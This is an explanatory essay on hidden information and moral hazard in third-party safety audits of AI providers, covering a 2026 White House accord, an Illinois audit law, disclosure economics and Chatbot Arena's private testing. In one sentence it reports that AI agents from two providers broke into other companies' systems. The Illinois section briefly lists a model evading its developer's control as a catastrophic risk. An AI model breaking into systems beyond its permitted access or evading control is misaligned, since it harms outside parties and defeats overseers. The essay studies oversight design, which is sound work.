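# Hidden information and moral hazard in third-party auditing of AI providers

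## The parties to an AI audit and what each can observe

The AI companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have pledged to hire an external safety auditor by 31 December 2026. In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a company's claims or conduct against criteria and reports its conclusion to people who cannot examine the company themselves. Investors have relied on audits of company accounts since the nineteenth century. AI safety audits are much newer, and there is little settled practice on who may carry them out, what the auditor may look at, or what a good result means.

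The provider is the company that trains an AI model and offers it for use, though statutes often call it the "developer". The auditor is the outside body, and the relying parties are the regulators, customers, investors, insurers and members of the public who act on its conclusion. One recurring difficulty is that the provider knows far more about its models than the auditor does and has some choice about what to show. Another is that once an audit exists, the provider and the relying parties may all become less careful than they were without it.

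### The White House accord

The December pledge adds dates to the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", an agreement that the six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. (A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time.) Before the signing, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, had broken into other companies' systems, according to the Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

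The accord, whose wording is reproduced in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), commits each company to four layers of controls. The company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its designers want) during training and deployment. It must empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. It must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". Finally, it must designate an independent committee of its board of directors to oversee the other three layers and receive the reports.

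"As intended" here means as the company itself intended, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak set of controls is operating as intended.

The September text had no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim to" convene the board committee to review compliance. (Elon Musk signed in September for xAI, but the December list of companies has SpaceX instead.) The order is slightly odd, since the deadline for hiring the auditor is a month before the deadline for the standards. The companies have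 set no date for finishing an audit.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not settle who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would presumably gain from stricter rules about who may sell them, but the complaint is fair. A company could meet the commitment by hiring either a specialist lab for a year of intrusive testing or a consultancy for two weeks of interviews.

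There is also no penalty for breaking the promise. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The auditor's reports go to the company's own board committee, and because the accord is not legally binding, the company decides whether anyone outside it reads them.

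### Two delegations

Economists study such arrangements as principal-agent problems. A principal is a person or organization that depends on another, the agent, to do something. "Agent" here does not mean an AI agent. When a hospital buys a model to draft patient notes and counts on the provider to have tested it properly, the hospital is the principal and the provider is the agent.

The hospital has no practical way to check. Trump described this difficulty for outsiders in September, in remarks that Duball quotes: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." An audit is supposed to help by adding two more delegations.

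Relying parties, such as a hospital, depend on the auditor to examine the provider on their behalf, which makes them the principals and the auditor their agent. But the auditor did not observe the model being trained and tested, so it depends on the provider for test results, logs and explanations. In this second relationship, the auditor is the principal and the provider is the agent. The hospital therefore reads a conclusion based on material the provider supplied.

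An auditor may miss a problem by being careless with complete records or by working diligently from incomplete ones. In either case the auditor will issue a clean report, and the hospital relying on it cannot tell whether the report is sound or, if it isn't, which of the two failures occurred. A further complication is that the provider usually chooses and pays the auditor, even though the audit is supposed to serve others.

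Hidden information means facts that the agent knows and the principal does not. Suppose a provider runs a test five times to see whether its model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Four runs look fine and one looks bad. The provider decides that the bad run had a technical fault and reports only the average of the other four. It may be right about the fault, but nobody else can judge, because nobody else knows there was a fifth run.

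Hidden action is conduct that others cannot observe. Suppose the same provider promises that its staff review every alert from the software that watches the model for misuse. An outsider can perhaps confirm that someone clicked "reviewed" on each alert, but it is much harder to establish whether the reviewer spent ten minutes on it or ten seconds. Hidden information and hidden action call for somewhat different remedies, because an auditor with full access could find the record of a dropped test run, while a reviewer's effort may leave no record.

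Duball relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. The staff's concerns were hidden information, and the decision to hurry was hidden action. By this account, the public learned of them after the hack, through the newspaper's report on the emails.

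Moral hazard means taking less care because others cannot observe the lapse or will bear part of the loss. The term comes from insurance, where a person with a fire policy may take less care to prevent fires. Suppose an extra month of security testing would cost an AI provider $2 million and cut the probability of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. The testing would reduce expected harm by $10 million, so it is worth doing. But if the provider would pay for only a tenth of the damage, with victims and taxpayers bearing the rest, its own expected saving would be $1 million, which is less than the cost of the testing, so it skips the testing.

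More generally, let c be the cost of a precaution, Δp the reduction it brings in the probability of an accident, H the harm, and s the share of the harm that the provider bears. The precaution is worth taking, for everyone together, if

Δp × H > c

but the provider gains from taking it only if

s × Δp × H > c.

Whenever s is below one, some precautions pass the upper test but fail the lower one, and a provider that follows its own financial interest will not take them.

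If customers or regulators could see whether an AI provider took a precaution, they could require it by refusing to buy or grant permission without it. They can't do this when the provider's actions are hidden, and an audit is an attempt to restore that ability. It works only if the auditor can detect a missing precaution and the provider faces consequences when that happens. The auditor is also an agent with hidden actions, because the parties relying on the audit see the signed report but not how thoroughly the auditor checked.

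### Audits, evaluations and the records behind them

An audit is different from a model evaluation, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. In a model evaluation, the evaluator gives a model a set of tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and records how often it succeeds. The result describes what the model did under those conditions.

An auditor begins with a claim or a rule. For example, the provider may have stated that it tests every model for hacking ability before release and holds back any model that scores above a certain level. To check whether this is true, the auditor collects evidence on whether the test took place before the release date, whether the provider ran it on the version it released or an earlier one, who saw the score, and what they did about it. An evaluation can supply evidence for an audit, and an auditor may want to repeat one, but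 even an excellent evaluation leaves most of these questions unanswered.

The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", so a company could satisfy it with either kind of work. Desai argues that both kinds of expertise are necessary, because technical evaluators understand model behavior and attack scenarios, while assurance professionals have experience with governance, internal controls and supporting evidence. A new product from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and a company called AIUC is meant to combine the two. It pairs SOC 2, an established examination of a service company's controls, with a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

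Whoever does the work will need two bodies of records, and the provider ordinarily creates and stores both.

- Evaluation data are the records of tests run on a model. They include the test questions and their successive versions, the exact version of the model under test, and the settings, for instance how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and whether its safeguards were switched on. They also include the full transcripts, the scores and any runs that the provider discarded.
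- Deployment data are the records of a model in use. They include conversations with users, the actions that AI agents took on computers, the alerts that safety monitors raised, and the files on incidents, with what the staff concluded and did.

An outsider with access to a model can at least run a new evaluation and compare the results, but has no equivalent check for deployment data, because nobody can rerun past conversations.

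### The Illinois Act: who must have an audit, and of what

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Senate Bill 315, goes further than the accord's promise by requiring the largest AI companies to have an annual outside audit from 2028. The enrolled text, the version both chambers passed, specifies several matters that the accord's signers left vague.

A company needs an auditor if it is a "large frontier developer", meaning that it trains a frontier model and, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Smaller companies that train frontier models do not need an audit, but they must still publish basic information about each new model, report serious incidents and refrain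 from materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

The Act mainly covers catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It would also have to result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An Illinois audit will therefore have little bearing on privacy, bias or harm to an individual user.

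From 1 January 2028 each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages these risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company treats a model's capabilities as potentially catastrophic, the mitigations it applies, the security of its unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using its models internally. An auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that contains these duties. Because the company chooses its own thresholds and mitigations, the auditor largely measures the company against its own plan, much as under the accord, although the legislature fixed the list of topics and made the plan public.

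The audit does not directly cover the duty to report critical safety incidents to the state, which is in a different section of the Illinois Act, although the developer's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to such incidents. The Act also treats outside evaluations and audits separately. A developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must summarize how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model. It must also hire an auditor, and an outside evaluation does not satisfy that requirement.

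The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The company must retain an auditor every year. As with the accord, the auditor has no fixed deadline for finishing.

The developer picks the auditor and may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest", which leaves some doubt about whether a firm that also sells the developer consulting services may audit it. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that brings in specialists could qualify.

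### What the Illinois auditor may see and keep

The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The wording is broad, but the Illinois General Assembly named nobody to decide what is reasonably necessary when auditor and developer disagree, so in practice the developer, which holds the materials, decides first. An auditor could make a strong case for seeing the discarded fifth run, for example, but only if they already knew it existed.

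The developer may also impose security protocols on the auditor to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. It can also restrict copying, keeping or removing materials, possibly to the point of forbidding all three.

There are good reasons not to let auditors keep the evidence they review. For example, the transcript of a successful bioweapons test should not be on an auditor's laptop. But an auditor may then leave with only a conclusion, and if a dispute arises two years later about what the evidence was, the auditor will have to rely on memory while the developer still has the evidence. The legislature did not require auditors to keep notes or work papers, though it evidently expected some to do so, since it exempted these documents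 from public-records requests in case they ever reach the state.

Staff are another possible source, but the Act does not protect them when they report to the outside auditor. It protects employees who work on safety incidents only when they report a substantial danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, to a superior, or to a colleague with authority to investigate. An engineer who wanted to tell the auditor about the fifth run would have to look for protection in some other law.

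The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must assess internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has designated and empowered senior people to run them. It must also list the audit personnel, their conflicts of interest and the procedures for managing those conflicts, and set out the methodology and the nature of the information reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. The auditor does not have to list what they asked for and did not get, which is unfortunate because a reader worried about hidden information would probably look for that first.

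### What Illinois officials and the public receive

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency.

The Act lets state officials request access to the audit report, but the access it grants them is also "with redactions." The Illinois General Assembly also exempted from public-records requests any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the agency or the Attorney General. That exemption protects a full copy if officials obtain one, but it does not require the developer to provide one. The Attorney General may be able to compel production under other powers, which the Act leaves intact.

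The developer makes the redactions and may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it as far as those concerns permit. No procedure exists for an official to compare the redacted text with the original. The next year's auditor could do so, because it is entitled to unredacted versions of everything published and the redaction rules are within the scope of its audit. This check would be useful but slow, and it depends on a firm that the developer again selects.

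Officials also have some other sources, all written by the developer. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, but the report need only contain the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Large developers must also send a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. The Act does not give officials the power to examine a model themselves, although European Union law gives its regulators that power.

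The developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, and must keep any information it redacts for five years. These duties do not cover the test transcripts and logs the auditor relied on, so the evidence for the audit's conclusion could easily be gone while the developer still has the report.

Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest companies it is a negligible share. Only the Attorney General can sue under the Act, so injured people cannot. Violations include failing to have the audit done, failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow one's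 own framework. A statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt. Obstructing an auditor is not a separate violation, although the Attorney General could argue that an audit done without the necessary materials does not meet the Act's requirements. These civil penalties apply to developers and not to auditors, even careless ones.

### The FRONTIER Act

A developer may eventually be able to meet Illinois's requirements by complying with a federal law, if that law requires substantially equivalent audits and incident reports and the state designates it. The obvious candidate is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it would set national requirements for independent audits that vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In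 September, OpenAI endorsed the bill's audit requirement, the company's first support for a federal mandate of that kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. As of 17 September, however, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). At the end of that month, Duball described Congress as at an impasse and Trump as still opposed to federal legislation.

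## Hidden information: what a provider can withhold from an auditor

Hidden information can ruin a market even when no seller lies. Economists usually explain this with the used-car example from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970). The owner of a used car knows whether it is good or a "lemon", but buyers can't tell. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, and the owners of good cars would rather keep them than accept that price.

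In Akerlof's example, cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has quality 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer. If buyers offer 0.75, owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and the average car is then worth only about 0.56 to buyers. At any price p, the average quality on offer is p/2, which buyers value at only 3p/4, so nobody trades. Akerlof counts this lost business as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

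The market for AI models has not collapsed. Customers can see whether a model writes working code, and they pay for that. They can't see how carefully the provider tested the model for rare and dangerous behavior, so they pay for the level of care they expect from the industry on average. Akerlof points out that in such a market the returns to good quality go mainly to sellers as a group. A provider that doubles its safety testing bears all of the cost but shares the improved reputation with its competitors, so providers will probably test too little.

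A careful provider has an obvious response, which is to publish its test results.

### Why silence can give a provider away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers in 1981, argued that sellers will publish even mediocre and bad results. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains the argument with students' grades. Suppose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. An employer will assume that a student who withholds a grade average has the average of the rest, which is 2.9. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 therefore does better by revealing theirs. Once they do, the average of the remaining students falls to 2.45, so those between 2.45 and 2.9 reveal theirs as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the student with a 2.0 has nothing to gain from revealing it.

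To prove this, suppose some results stayed hidden and outsiders valued a silent seller at v, the average of those hidden results. Sellers would keep quiet only if their own results were below v, but the average of numbers that are all below v can't equal v.

Full voluntary disclosure by AI providers depends on four conditions: everyone must know that the provider has a result, publication must cost nothing, readers must be able to trust what the provider publishes, and they must draw the right conclusion from silence. If all four held, no law would need to require disclosure, and auditors would only have to confirm that published results were true. Auditors can help readers trust published results but do little to meet the other three conditions.

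One reason a provider may withhold a safety score is that publishing it has a cost, perhaps because it reveals something useful to competitors. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and publication costs c. A provider with score T gets T − c by publishing. If it and every provider with a lower score stay silent, outsiders will value it at T/2, the average for that group. It is indifferent when T − c = T/2, or T = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, all scores below 0.2 stay hidden, even though everyone knows they exist.

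### Dye's exception: nobody knows whether there was a test

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set that kind of cost aside by asking why managers hold back information whose release would move the share price but not affect future earnings. His answer was that outsiders don't know whether the manager has the information. An AI provider that publishes no score on a bioweapons test may never have run one, and it would have trouble proving that it hadn't. Providers with bad results can therefore pass for providers with no results. The discarded fifth run in the earlier example works the same way.

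How much can they hide? Suppose again that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each provider has a result with probability q. Outsiders value a silent provider at the average score they would expect of it. Let t be the score at which a provider is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. The silent providers are then of two kinds:

- A share 1 − q of all providers have no result, and their expected score is 1/2.
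- A share q × t have a result below t, and their average score is t/2.

The value that outsiders place on silence is the weighted average of the two, and at the point of indifference it equals t:

t = [(1 − q)/2 + q t²/2] / [(1 − q) + q t]

Multiplying out gives q t² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q.

If the probability that a provider has a result is q = 0.75, the threshold t for publishing it is one third. Out of 100 providers, 25 have no result, 25 withhold a score below one third, and 50 publish. An outsider should therefore assume a 50% chance that a silent provider is withholding a score.

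| Probability that a provider has a result (q) | Scores withheld: all those below | Providers that stay silent | Silent providers hiding a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As q approaches 1, t approaches 0 and unravelling returns, but rather slowly. Even when outsiders are 99% sure that a result exists, the worst 9% of scores stay hidden, and those scores matter most for safety.

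Every published score in this example is true. An auditor could check each one against the original records, find no errors and sign a clean report, while a quarter of all providers (at q = 0.75) were hiding a bad result. The auditor lacks completeness, meaning assurance that nothing relevant is missing from the records.

Policymakers should try to raise q. A law could do this by requiring providers to register each safety test before running it, listing the date, the test and the model version. Outsiders would then know that a registered test had a result, or at least that the provider owed them an explanation, and they would again treat silence as a bad sign. Registration has to come first because a provider that could wait for the score would register only tests with good scores.

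A provider can get around a register by running tests without registering them, so someone must be able to detect unregistered runs. It can also decide not to test. Dye's q is a fixed number, but real providers choose how much to investigate, and a provider that must disclose whatever it finds may prefer not to investigate. Requiring providers to register tests therefore works better if they are also required to run certain tests.

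The model may be too pessimistic about some providers. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than such models can explain. This may be because managers want a reputation for candor and fear lawsuits if they keep quiet, whereas the models assume that they care only about the immediate share price. But the models also assume that outsiders are suitably suspicious of silence. If customers never notice that a score is missing, providers can hide more than the table indicates.

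### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective publication in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that publishes a ranking of chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site's operators convert the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the strength of contestants from pairwise contests. A high rank attracts press coverage and industry attention.

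Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, assembled records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected a random sample of contests from the site between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models running under temporary names. They found 27 such models from Meta in the period before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. A provider saw the scores of its private variants and did not have to publish them.

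A provider in this position can test N variants and publish only the best. Each score reflects a model's true strength plus some luck, since the number of votes is finite. The highest of several scores tends to include good luck, so on average it overstates the model's strength. This is true even if all N variants are identical.

The size of the effect is disputed. Singh, Nan and colleagues simulated it but report the result inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. They also tried it on the real site. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. (Most of the authors worked at Cohere, a provider with models on the leaderboard, and the test models were Cohere's own.)

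LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulated gain depends on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimated that 50 private tests would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink toward zero as new visitors voted. It said that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine. It also argued that the two identical copies' scores did not really differ, because their margins of error overlapped.

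That last point is correct, but it also explains why publishing only the higher score would mislead people. The margins were about 20 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, chance moves a score with a standard deviation of roughly 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. This is far less than 100 points, and LMArena is right that fresh votes would gradually remove it, so the bias in a listed score is probably modest and temporary.

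The bigger problem with Llama 4 was that Meta had submitted a different model to LMArena from the one it released. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the listed version was customized "to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the released version to the site and changed its rules.

The site, now called Arena, sets out its rules in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). If a provider releases a model that it tested anonymously, the score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. A provider that wants a listing shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and nobody can halt the test of a public model once it begins. But providers may test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw any they like. Singh, Nan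 and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of private variants, for example at three at a time. Arena did not go that far, so its readers still can't see how many variants a listed model beat.

Chatbot Arena votes measure what visitors like, not safety. The case is still useful because outsiders could count the private variants, which they could do only since the tests ran on a public website. If a provider tried 27 variants on its own safety test, on its own computers, outsiders could not sample them.

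### Which reports to check

No auditor can check everything, so someone has to decide which reports are worth the expense of verifying. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers people who alone know what resources they have unless someone pays to verify them. Townsend wanted, among other things, to explain why so many loans are simple debts, with a fixed repayment that doesn't depend on how well the borrower does.

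Suppose a borrower owes 40 and will earn between 0 and 100. If the borrower pays the 40, the lender does not need to know the true income, because it would receive 40 regardless. If the borrower claims to have earned only 15, the lender pays for an inspection of the books and takes whatever income the inspection finds. The borrower gains nothing by lying in either case, and the lender pays for inspections only when the borrower claims to have earned less than it owes.

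An AI provider is tempted to overstate safety, so an auditor should check a report that a model passed a safety test and is ready for sale. The auditor has little reason to doubt a provider that admits its model failed and holds the model back. In lending, the borrower is tempted to understate income, so the lender checks reports of low income.

This makes verification much more expensive than it is for lenders, who rarely inspect because most borrowers repay. Most providers presumably report that the models they want to sell are safe, so an auditor who followed the rule would check nearly every release.

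Random checks would cost less, but they need larger penalties. Suppose the auditor checks one reassuring report in four, and a provider caught lying loses whatever it gained and pays a fine. A lie worth G then succeeds three times out of four, so the fine must exceed 3G to make lying unprofitable. Illinois's maximum penalty for a repeat violation is $3 million, which by itself would deter only lies worth less than $1 million. An early release of a leading model could easily be worth more than that.

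Townsend's model is a good guide to when an auditor should inspect, but it also assumes that whoever pays for verification learns the truth. That holds for a lender who inspects a borrower's complete books to learn their income, but not for even a very thorough auditor of an AI provider if records are missing or deleted.

### Rules that unsafe providers would avoid

A regulator could save much of this expense if unsafe providers chose to stay out of the market. It could encourage this through what economists call screening, which means offering terms that appeal only to safe providers, much as an insurer might offer a cheap policy with a large deductible to attract careful drivers.

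*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is possible for AI. In the paper, the regulator cannot look inside a model and sees only how it behaves on a limited sample of tests. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a license from a menu. Each license sets how much the provider may earn, up to a cap, based on the test results. The regulator must write the menu so that a provider that breaks the rules can't expect to recover its fee under any license, while every provider that follows them can find a license that leaves it better off.

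One of their experiments used a fee of 15 and a cap of 250. The simplest license with those numbers would let a provider earn 250 if it passes a test and nothing if it fails. If the test is strict enough that a non-compliant provider passes at most 6% of the time, that provider can expect to earn at most 15, which only covers the fee, so it has no reason to enter. A compliant provider that passes half the time can expect to earn 125, so it does have a reason to enter. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know which providers are compliant.

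The experiment used models that tell land birds from water birds in photographs. The non-compliant model often relied on the background, such as water behind the bird, and its license never became valuable enough to recover the fee. The compliant model relied on the background less, and the value of its license rose to the cap.

The main result is a theorem that a rule can work this way only if every random mixture of behaviors that break the rule also breaks it. In mathematical terms, the set of non-compliant distributions of evidence must be closed and convex. Suppose a regulator requires a model to refuse at least 85% of dangerous biology requests and 85% of dangerous hacking requests. One model refuses 100% of the biology requests and 80% of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each request to one of the two with equal probability will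 refuse 90% of each kind and pass, without having improved either model.

A checklist that requires a provider to pass every item usually has this flaw, which is awkward for regulators. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues suggest either banning the mixtures too, which would exclude some compliant providers, or replacing the checklist with something like a weighted average. But an average would let a model make up for poor results on biology with good results on hacking.

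The screening scheme rests on strong assumptions. Providers must know how compliant they are and want to maximize expected profit. The regulator must be able to charge a fee and limit earnings, which is far more power than Illinois gives its officials. Most importantly, the sample must represent how the model really behaves. If the provider supplies the sample, or runs a more cautious model while the regulator tests it, an unsafe provider can expect to pass and will be willing to pay the fee. A behavior that appears once in ten million conversations may also be absent from any sample of reasonable size. Screening could reduce auditing, but the regulator would still need evidence that was not selected by the provider.

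### The case for secrecy, and the answers to it

Providers have reasons for secrecy that have nothing to do with hiding bad results. One is the protection of trade secrets, and another is the fear that people will game a system once they know how it works. (Security is a further objection, but it mostly concerns how auditors should get access.)

The trade-secret argument is that a provider spends heavily on its data and training methods, and will spend less if competitors can copy them for free. Companies in other industries behave as if this matters. Smith notes that firms frequently redact the contracts they must file with US securities regulators. Managers know what is in those contracts, so Dye's explanation doesn't apply, and the cost of disclosure is a more plausible one.

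The strength of the argument depends on what the provider would disclose and to whom. A training recipe is valuable to a competitor. Error rates, a list of the tests the provider ran, and the fact that a model failed a safety test twice before passing are much less valuable. An auditor with a duty of confidentiality is also not a competitor. In the earlier formula, providers hide all scores below 2c, so if a confidential audit halved the disclosure cost c, it would halve the range of scores that they hide from the auditor.

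Secrecy lets a company profit from its inventions, but this encourages good inventions only if buyers can tell them from bad ones. When they can't, as in Akerlof's market, secrecy may equally well protect the profits of a company that has found a cheaper way to look safe.

The gaming argument comes from systems that make decisions about people. A tax authority does not publish the exact formula it uses to select returns for audit, because tax cheats would adjust their returns to fit. An AI provider can make the same argument about the software that detects misuse. But disclosure leads to harmful gaming only if the system relies on imperfect signs of what it is looking for, and the disclosure concerns signs that people can easily change to get a better result without improving their conduct. The exact phrases that trigger a misuse alert meet all of these conditions, since a criminal can reword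 the request. Users can't do anything with the number of safety tests that a provider ran and discarded, so disclosing that number meets none of the conditions.

Providers can game tests too. Singh, Nan and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. Raising the share of this data from zero to 70% of the training mix increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI model, so the result may not carry over to its live site. Still, the result gives auditors a good reason to keep their test questions secret from providers, so the gaming argument supports some secrecy, but partly for the auditor's benefit.

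A provider gains from a secrecy claim whether or not the claim is true, so an auditor shouldn't accept one on the provider's word. Dye's formula applies here too because, as Smith points out, the silent managers with no bad news to hide could include some who have information but can't credibly convey it. If a quarter of providers genuinely need secrecy, the rest can make the same claim and hide the worst third of their scores. Fewer bad scores would stay hidden if an independent reviewer could examine each claim in confidence and reject the false ones.

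Disclosure can also come in stages. A provider could start by disclosing facts that are nearly harmless to reveal, such as which tests it ran, how many times, on which versions of the model and with what error rates. It would have to give the auditor the underlying records if those facts looked odd or if it could not produce them. Trade secrecy would not explain why a provider that sells a model for high-stakes work had never calculated its error rates.

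Confidential review requires the public to trust one more agent whose work it can't observe. That is a reason to publish the facts that are nearly harmless to disclose and to keep confidential treatment for the records that need it.

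## Moral hazard: how audits change the care that providers and others take

Even when an auditor sees every relevant record, an audit can leave the public less safe if other people respond to it by checking less. Both the provider and the parties relying on the audit are prone to this over-reliance on monitors. An audit can also change which risks a provider works on, and the provider can change the product after the auditor leaves.

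### How a second check can let more faults through

Suppose a provider's internal safety team misses 10% of the serious faults in its models, and an outside auditor misses 30%. If the two miss faults independently, only 3% escape both. But if the provider decides that the audit makes its internal team partly redundant, and cuts the team until it misses 40%, then 12% escape both. That is more than the 10% the original team missed without an auditor. With this auditor, more faults escape than before whenever the internal team misses more than a third of them.

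Would a provider really cut that far? A simple model suggests that it might. Let m be the internal team's miss rate, L the provider's own loss when a fault escapes, and k a number that sets the cost of checking. Assume that each halving of m costs the same amount. The provider then minimizes

k × ln(1/m) + L × m

and chooses m = k/L. An auditor who misses a share a of faults reduces the last term to a × L × m, because the auditor catches the rest. The provider now chooses m = k/(aL), and the combined miss rate, a × m, is k/L, exactly where it started. With a = 0.3, the internal team slips from 10% to 33%, the provider saves money, and the public gains nothing.

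If the provider overestimates the auditor, the public loses. A provider who believes that the auditor misses only 25% will let its own team slip to 40%, which produces the 12% above. (The exact offset depends on the assumed cost of checking. If improvements become more expensive as the team gets better, the provider cuts less and the audit still does some good.)

This model leaves out the provider's loss when the auditor catches a fault, which includes delay, repairs and embarrassment. Let F be this loss. Each fault that the internal team misses then causes the provider an average loss of aL + (1 − a)F, compared with L without an audit. The audit raises the average loss only if F is greater than L.

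For example, suppose an escaped fault costs the provider $10 million, a caught one costs $1 million in delay, and the auditor catches 70% of the faults that the provider misses. The auditor reduces the value of finding a fault internally from $10 million to $3.7 million, so the provider has less reason to pay for a good internal team. If the auditor publishes its findings and each one costs the provider $20 million in lost business, the value rises to $17 million. An audit therefore encourages internal checking when a caught fault costs the provider more than an escaped one. Under the White House accord, the results go to the company's own board committee, so a caught fault may cost the company little. The Illinois Act at least requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted report.

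The auditor can also examine the internal team, and Illinois requires a detailed assessment of internal controls. An auditor would probably notice if the team had lost half its staff, but would have more trouble noticing if the same people now spent half as long on each alert.

### Effort follows the audit

A provider can also keep its safety budget constant and move the money to whatever the auditor examines. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this problem in 1991 in their multitask model. In the model, a worker has several tasks, the employer can measure only some of them, and time spent on one leaves less for the others. Stronger rewards for the measured tasks then draw effort away from the rest. The usual example is a teacher who is paid according to test scores and spends less time on anything the test leaves out.

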